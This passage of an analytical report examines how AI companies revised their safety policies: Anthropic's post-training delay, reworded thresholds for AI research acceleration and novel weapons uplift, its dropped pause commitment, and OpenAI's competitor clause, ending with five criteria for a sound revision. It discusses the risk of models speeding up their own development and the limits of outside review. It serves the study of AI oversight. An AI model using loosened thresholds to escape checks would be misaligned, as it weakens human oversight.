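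On 30 November, Amodei announced stronger measures along with the delay to training described at the start of this report. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur doesn't connect these steps to the threshold. Amodei presented them as a move to a higher standard and said no incident had prompted them.

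To address the feared failure directly, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. If such a model arrived every 60 days, that research would have to rely on an older model about a quarter of the time. Amodei wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry. At the same rate of arrival, each model's wait would last at least until its successor was ready, which would do far more to weaken the loop of models helping to build better models.

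### Three other revisions

The August Risk Report also uses the "functionally substitute" wording for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give the relevant people significant uplift, but concludes that the models don't meet the new threshold.

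Anthropic changed the wording because it sees rare expertise as the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon, so a model becomes much more dangerous when it can replace that expertise. This is a sensible account of the threat, but the models may already have met the old threshold, so rewording it may have changed the verdict. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the new threshold but asks what result would have crossed it. Without an answer, models could pass the dangerous point through a series of improvements that each look too small to matter.

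In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had made important decisions in reliance on the old promises. He regards the new document as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. Peter Wildeford, whom he cites, thinks that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic's later decision to delay training shows that it may still hold back without a commitment. It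 also shows the weakness of that arrangement, since Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have chosen none.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, so OpenAI could loosen its requirements without rewriting the framework.

### Criteria for a sound revision

These cases suggest five criteria, each of which addresses a way that a revision can mislead:

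- It cites new evidence about the failure. A test that has saturated or a barrier that turned out to be weaker counts as evidence. A competitor's behaviour may be a reason to accept more risk, but it is no evidence that the risk has fallen.
- The company makes it before it knows how the next model scores. Otherwise it can choose the wording that gives the answer it wants. If a fault appears only during testing, the company can apply the old rule to that model and the new one to later models.
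- The company states whether the change loosens the rule. It can check this by applying both wordings to its last few models and publishing every verdict that differs.
- The old version stays in view. Anthropic does this for its safety roadmap, where it keeps each former goal with its original text, the date it was set and the reason for its removal.
- Someone without a stake in the release reviews it, preferably before it takes effect.

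| Revision | Basis for the change | Timing | Effect | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, August 2026 | Closer link to a self-reinforcing speed-up | The pace was already near the limit | Mixed | METR reviewed its use afterwards |
| Novel weapons, August 2026 | Scarce expertise limits such attacks | Models may already have met the old wording | Looser | MCNAIR reviewed a later decision under it |
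| Pause commitment, February 2026 | Competitors might not pause | Before Anthropic announced any such pause | Looser | Critics responded afterwards |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A competitor's release | Written in advance | Looser when used | OpenAI assesses its own case |

The AI research revision does best because it replaced opinions about full automation with a measurement of acceleration, which answered one of METR's main criticisms, and led Anthropic to an inconvenient determination. Its weakest point is timing. A reader would also need to know what the 2024 rule, which had a different baseline, would have implied for the same models.

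The revision to the novel weapons threshold has a plausible basis, but more than the other revisions, it needs a comparison of verdicts under the old and new wording. Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" as an alert level with its own required action and added "functionally substitute" above it. Anthropic would then still have had to act when a model crossed the first level.

OpenAI's clause and the removal of the pause commitment both fail the first criterion, because they are responses to competitors. The clause does better on openness, since OpenAI must announce any reduction. However, an outside reviewer should confirm that the competitor's model is as dangerous as OpenAI claims.

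Review is the hardest criterion to meet in full. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is to elect most of the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports. The Trust had not yet asked for one when The Next Web described the August report.
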